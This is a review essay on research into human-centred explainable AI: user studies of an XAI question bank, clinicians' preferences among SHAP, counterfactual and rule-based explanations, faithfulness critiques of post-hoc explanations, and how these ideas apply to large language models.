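The paper that introduced the question bank had 434 citations on Google Scholar by May 2023, but Lars Sipos and colleagues, in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, found no study that had tested the bank directly with end users. They recruited 12 art historians, who each thought aloud for about 25 minutes while using imgs.ai, a program that searches museum collections for visually similar pictures, on a task from their own research. Nobody asked the participants what they wanted explained, so any questions arose from the task. Three researchers then compared the transcripts with 49 questions from the bank and discussed each match until they agreed. When no question in the bank fitted a remark, they drafted a new one and kept it only if it could apply to other AI systems.

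Sipos and colleagues ended up with 11 new questions. Some are about the interface, such as whether users can upload their own pictures or what a button does, and these got their own category. Others ask how a setting affects the results, which museum a picture comes from, or why the program shows anything before the user has searched. Participants often asked who had made the tool, and they also wanted to know whether it was learning from what they did. Sipos and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of 20 users of a bird-identification app. All of them wanted information that would help them use the app well, but those who cared about its inner workings mostly had technical jobs.

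The bank's creators had left usability out because the existing guidelines on it didn't tell designers how to act. Sipos and colleagues reply that a need should count whether or not anyone can meet it. The objection is fair, because the list is meant to record what users want. Still, several of the new questions reflect the type of tool, since a search program returns objects that have a source and a quantity, whereas a risk model returns a score.

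The researchers also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Both are "Global how" questions, so confusing them wouldn't lead a team to the wrong row of the mapping guide. Vague terms such as "parameters" could cause bigger problems, and Sipos and colleagues advise teams to agree on definitions before they start. They wrote definitions for all the questions but had not yet tried them on anyone else.

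A team that followed the whole process would probably have heard the art historians' questions anyway, because the process begins with open interviews. The gaps in the question bank matter more to a team that uses it instead of interviewing users.

In *Information That Matters*, Timothée Schmude and colleagues studied 24 people who knew little about AI, including some a system might make decisions about. Half considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. A company had developed it for Austria's public employment service, but it never went live. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's sleep, movement and eating. Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could ask any questions for 15 minutes, then continue for another 15 with a shortened question bank to consult. A researcher answered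 aloud from prepared material.

The participants asked 388 questions. About two in five were about how people would use the system or the circumstances in which it would be introduced, such as who would be responsible for it, whether a job-seeker could still talk to a counsellor, and whether you could shower with the wristband on. The researchers matched none of these to the bank. Most questions about training data, and all those about reliability, came up only after participants had read the bank. Participants found the bank very useful because it raised points they hadn't considered.

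This complicates the 2021 paper's advice to use the question bank as a checklist when few users are available. If users have already read the list, a count of their questions partly reflects what was on it. A team that ranks categories by counting should at least record which questions users asked unprompted.

Eighteen questions were about why anyone wanted to deploy the system, and most of those concerned the employment algorithm. People who thought a system was risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. No explanation algorithm can answer a question about intentions, because the answer depends on an institution's decisions, not on the model. A model card can state a purpose, but a job-seeker who suspects the agency's motives may not believe what the agency says about them. Schmude and colleagues add that institutions sometimes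 keep their reasons private, and that anyone who explains those reasons has to interpret them.

After the question sessions, nine participants felt more confident about their vote. Participants' ratings of their own understanding mostly stayed the same, though four rose and six fell. Only four people had rated their understanding as poor to begin with, so there wasn't much room for improvement, and a decline could even be a good sign. One job-seeker whose rating fell explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." The study relied on self-ratings and had no comparison group that received different explanations or none.

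Schmude and colleagues describe their study as an application of the question-driven design process, but they applied only its central idea. They did not choose an algorithm, build a prototype or rank the questions to decide on a design, and a well-prepared person gave the explanations.

### Clinicians compare the techniques

Several recent studies have asked clinicians to judge techniques that appear in the mapping guide. The researchers picked the techniques themselves instead of deriving them from users' questions, so these studies test the guide's contents but not the design process.

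Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany about a prototype that warns of decompensation, a dangerous worsening of heart failure. Everyone saw the same prediction for the same patient, explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a rule from the anchors method. Twelve people ranked SHAP first. They liked that they could read the chart at a glance, although some needed to be told what a SHAP value was. Ten ranked the anchors rule last. It used only two laboratory values to place the patient in a risk band of 67–100%, and many participants said it was too simple or that they already knew it.

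The counterfactuals caused more serious problems. Six participants mistook three alternative scenarios for three successive measurements. Others objected that a doctor couldn't or shouldn't bring about the suggested changes, an objection the hospital team had also met with CEM. One participant pointed out that nobody can directly influence NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A cardiologist worried that the table might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise the patient's haemoglobin. These problems arose even though two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, had reviewed the explanations for plausibility before the interviews. This suggests that expert review, which the hospital team had also relied on to make CEM's output safe to act on, can miss such problems.

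The guide pairs these techniques with largely different questions, so the ranking does not show which technique is best overall. Clinicians' preferences may reflect which question they most want answered, or which display was better drawn. Eight of the 15 wanted a combination. One suggested showing SHAP by default and letting doctors click through to the counterfactuals when they needed more detail. These responses modestly support the guide's premise that different questions call for different techniques.

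SHAP was also the preferred method overall in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 10 clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Each clinician reviewed the cases of 10 real Covid patients, along with predictions of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could be treated at home. The researchers compared SHAP with AraucanaXAI, which grows a small decision tree around the case, and with a Bayesian network, a type of model that people can inspect directly. Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, but emergency doctors chose it only 44% of the time and the trees 36%. One emergency doctor liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. A team would need to learn such preferences from its own users before choosing among the techniques in the guide's "Why" row.

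More worryingly, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions even though they knew that some were wrong. Bergomi and colleagues had selected the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, meaning that they differed from what the hospital had done. Across 100 judgements, the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions.

The explanations may not be the cause, because nobody judged the cases without them, the wrong predictions came last, and those patients seem to have been harder to classify. Still, clinicians can like an explanation and find it useful even if it doesn't help them catch a mistake. Liao and Varshney had raised this concern in 2021, noting that designers of explanation techniques tend to assume people will study an explanation carefully, when people often take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

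### Explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when. Rudin concluded that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and she disputed the common belief that these must be less accurate.

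In the Pavia study, AraucanaXAI's trees gave the same prediction as the opaque model in 48 of 50 cases. SHAP matched the model in all 50, which is expected because SHAP's contributions add up to the model's prediction by design. An explanation can match the model's prediction and still misrepresent how the model reached it.

Two techniques can also explain the same prediction differently without either being faulty. LIME and SHAP, for instance, define a feature's contribution in different ways, so a team that picks one of them from the guide is also deciding which factors its users will see.

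Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia what they would make of two explanation techniques disagreeing. The techniques were applied to a tool that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning system. For one patient, the first technique's top factor was the vital sign behind the alarm, but the second technique left it out of its top three. For another patient, both techniques included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

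The clinicians mostly didn't mind, as long as the alert itself was accurate. It would send them to the patient, where they would make up their own minds. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". If clinicians use an explanation only as a prompt to go and look, a wrong factor does little harm. It could do more harm on a screen like the hospital project's, which suggests actions for each factor. Every alert in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews couldn't show how clinicians would react to a false alarm with a convincing explanation. The Pavia results give some reason to worry about that.

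Six of the Australian participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased, but designers in the 2020 interviews had given such questions low priority. This finding gives some support to the hospital team's decision to show uncertainty.

Haas and colleagues recommend readable models where feasible, an option that Liao and colleagues had also raised. But a model that an engineer can read may still confuse a doctor. The Bayesian network was the only readable model in the Pavia study, and clinicians gave it the lowest scores for both understandability and usefulness in making a decision, perhaps because the training session hadn't explained it well enough. A readable model removes the danger of a false explanation, but designers would still need to work out how to present the true one and find out what users want to know.

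### Use of the method without a comparison

*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes evaluations that involve no users from those in which people try a system in the setting where they would use it. The clinician studies involve the intended users, but they evaluate explanations on a screen. To evaluate a design process, researchers would have to compare what teams produce with and without it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the question-driven process. This isn't unusual, since researchers have proposed dozens of frameworks for human-centred XAI and evaluated them unevenly. In 2023, Sipos and colleagues still listed trying the question bank in the development of a real AI system as future work.

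People have kept using the questions. One research group paraphrased them so that a chatbot could recognise what a user was asking and reply with a suitable explanation. *Explainable AI Design Cards* (Bryan-Kinns, 2026) turned the questions into a card deck for designers. Designers use the deck to find out what people need AI for, explore what explanations those people need, select a strategy for each need, and choose an interface design to carry it out.

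The four card steps are close to the 2021 process, but they end with choosing an interface, while Liao and colleagues' process goes on to test it against user requirements. The card instructions credit the 2020 interview study and don't mention the 2021 paper. The questions seem to have spread further than the procedure built around them, perhaps because a list is easier to borrow. Their popularity suggests that designers find them handy, but it isn't evidence that they lead to better products.

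### Large language models

Unlike the prediction models Liao and colleagues had in mind, a large language model takes almost any text and returns more text. Most of the questions still apply to it. Someone who gets medical advice from a chatbot may want to know what data it learned from, how often it is wrong, why it gave this answer and what would change the answer. Developers can still document the data and test the system, though a single accuracy figure means less when people use the same model for thousands of tasks.

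The techniques for explaining single predictions transfer less well to language models. SHAP divides one number among a list of inputs, but a prompt can contain thousands of words whose meanings depend on one another, and the output may be several paragraphs long. An engineer can calculate how much each word of the prompt affected the probability of the next word in the answer, but a doctor could hardly learn from those figures why the model recommended a drug. CEM and other counterfactual methods require a defined outcome to change, which an open-ended answer doesn't have. Users can investigate "What if" questions themselves by editing the prompt, but the answer may change because of the new wording rather than the fact they meant to vary.

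They can also just ask the model why. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented clinic to show why this may not be enough. The clinic fast-tracks patients with chest pain if they score at least 2 points. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) adds 1, and being over 65 adds 0.5, while a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. A high troponin result then raises the score to 2.5, and anyone can see what changed the decision and what would reverse it.

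The clinic then adds a chat assistant. A doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin were normal, and the assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture but that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. This sounds reasonable, but the doctor can't check it, and the model could still give a different answer if the troponin does turn out normal. Pafla and colleagues made up the exchange to illustrate an argument, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. They also limit their criticism to open-ended chat, and accept that a language model could be part of a system that gives people something stable to inspect and change. The system that Vlases and Morrison proposed would be one example. An assistant that reran the clinic's points score with normal troponin could also have told the doctor exactly what would happen, which is that the score would be 1.5 and the patient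 would not be fast-tracked.

Other researchers try to explain language models by studying their internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Pafla and colleagues think this is useful for analysis and debugging but doubt it will give users what they need. To make a huge network understandable, researchers have to reduce it to simpler objects, such as diagrams of "circuits", and may then mistake their own concepts for the model's. Rudin's complaint about post-hoc explanations also applies to this approach.

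In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan keep the starting point of the 2021 paper. They argue that transparency should support people's understanding, and that what people need to understand depends on who they are and what they are trying to do. They discuss four ways to provide transparency: reporting on models, publishing evaluation results, giving explanations and communicating uncertainty. They consider it an open question how well each works for language models. Three of the four belong to the Performance, Data and Output rows of the mapping guide, where the answers come mainly from testing and documentation. Those rows need the least adaptation for language models, and the rows that consist mainly of explanation algorithms need the most.
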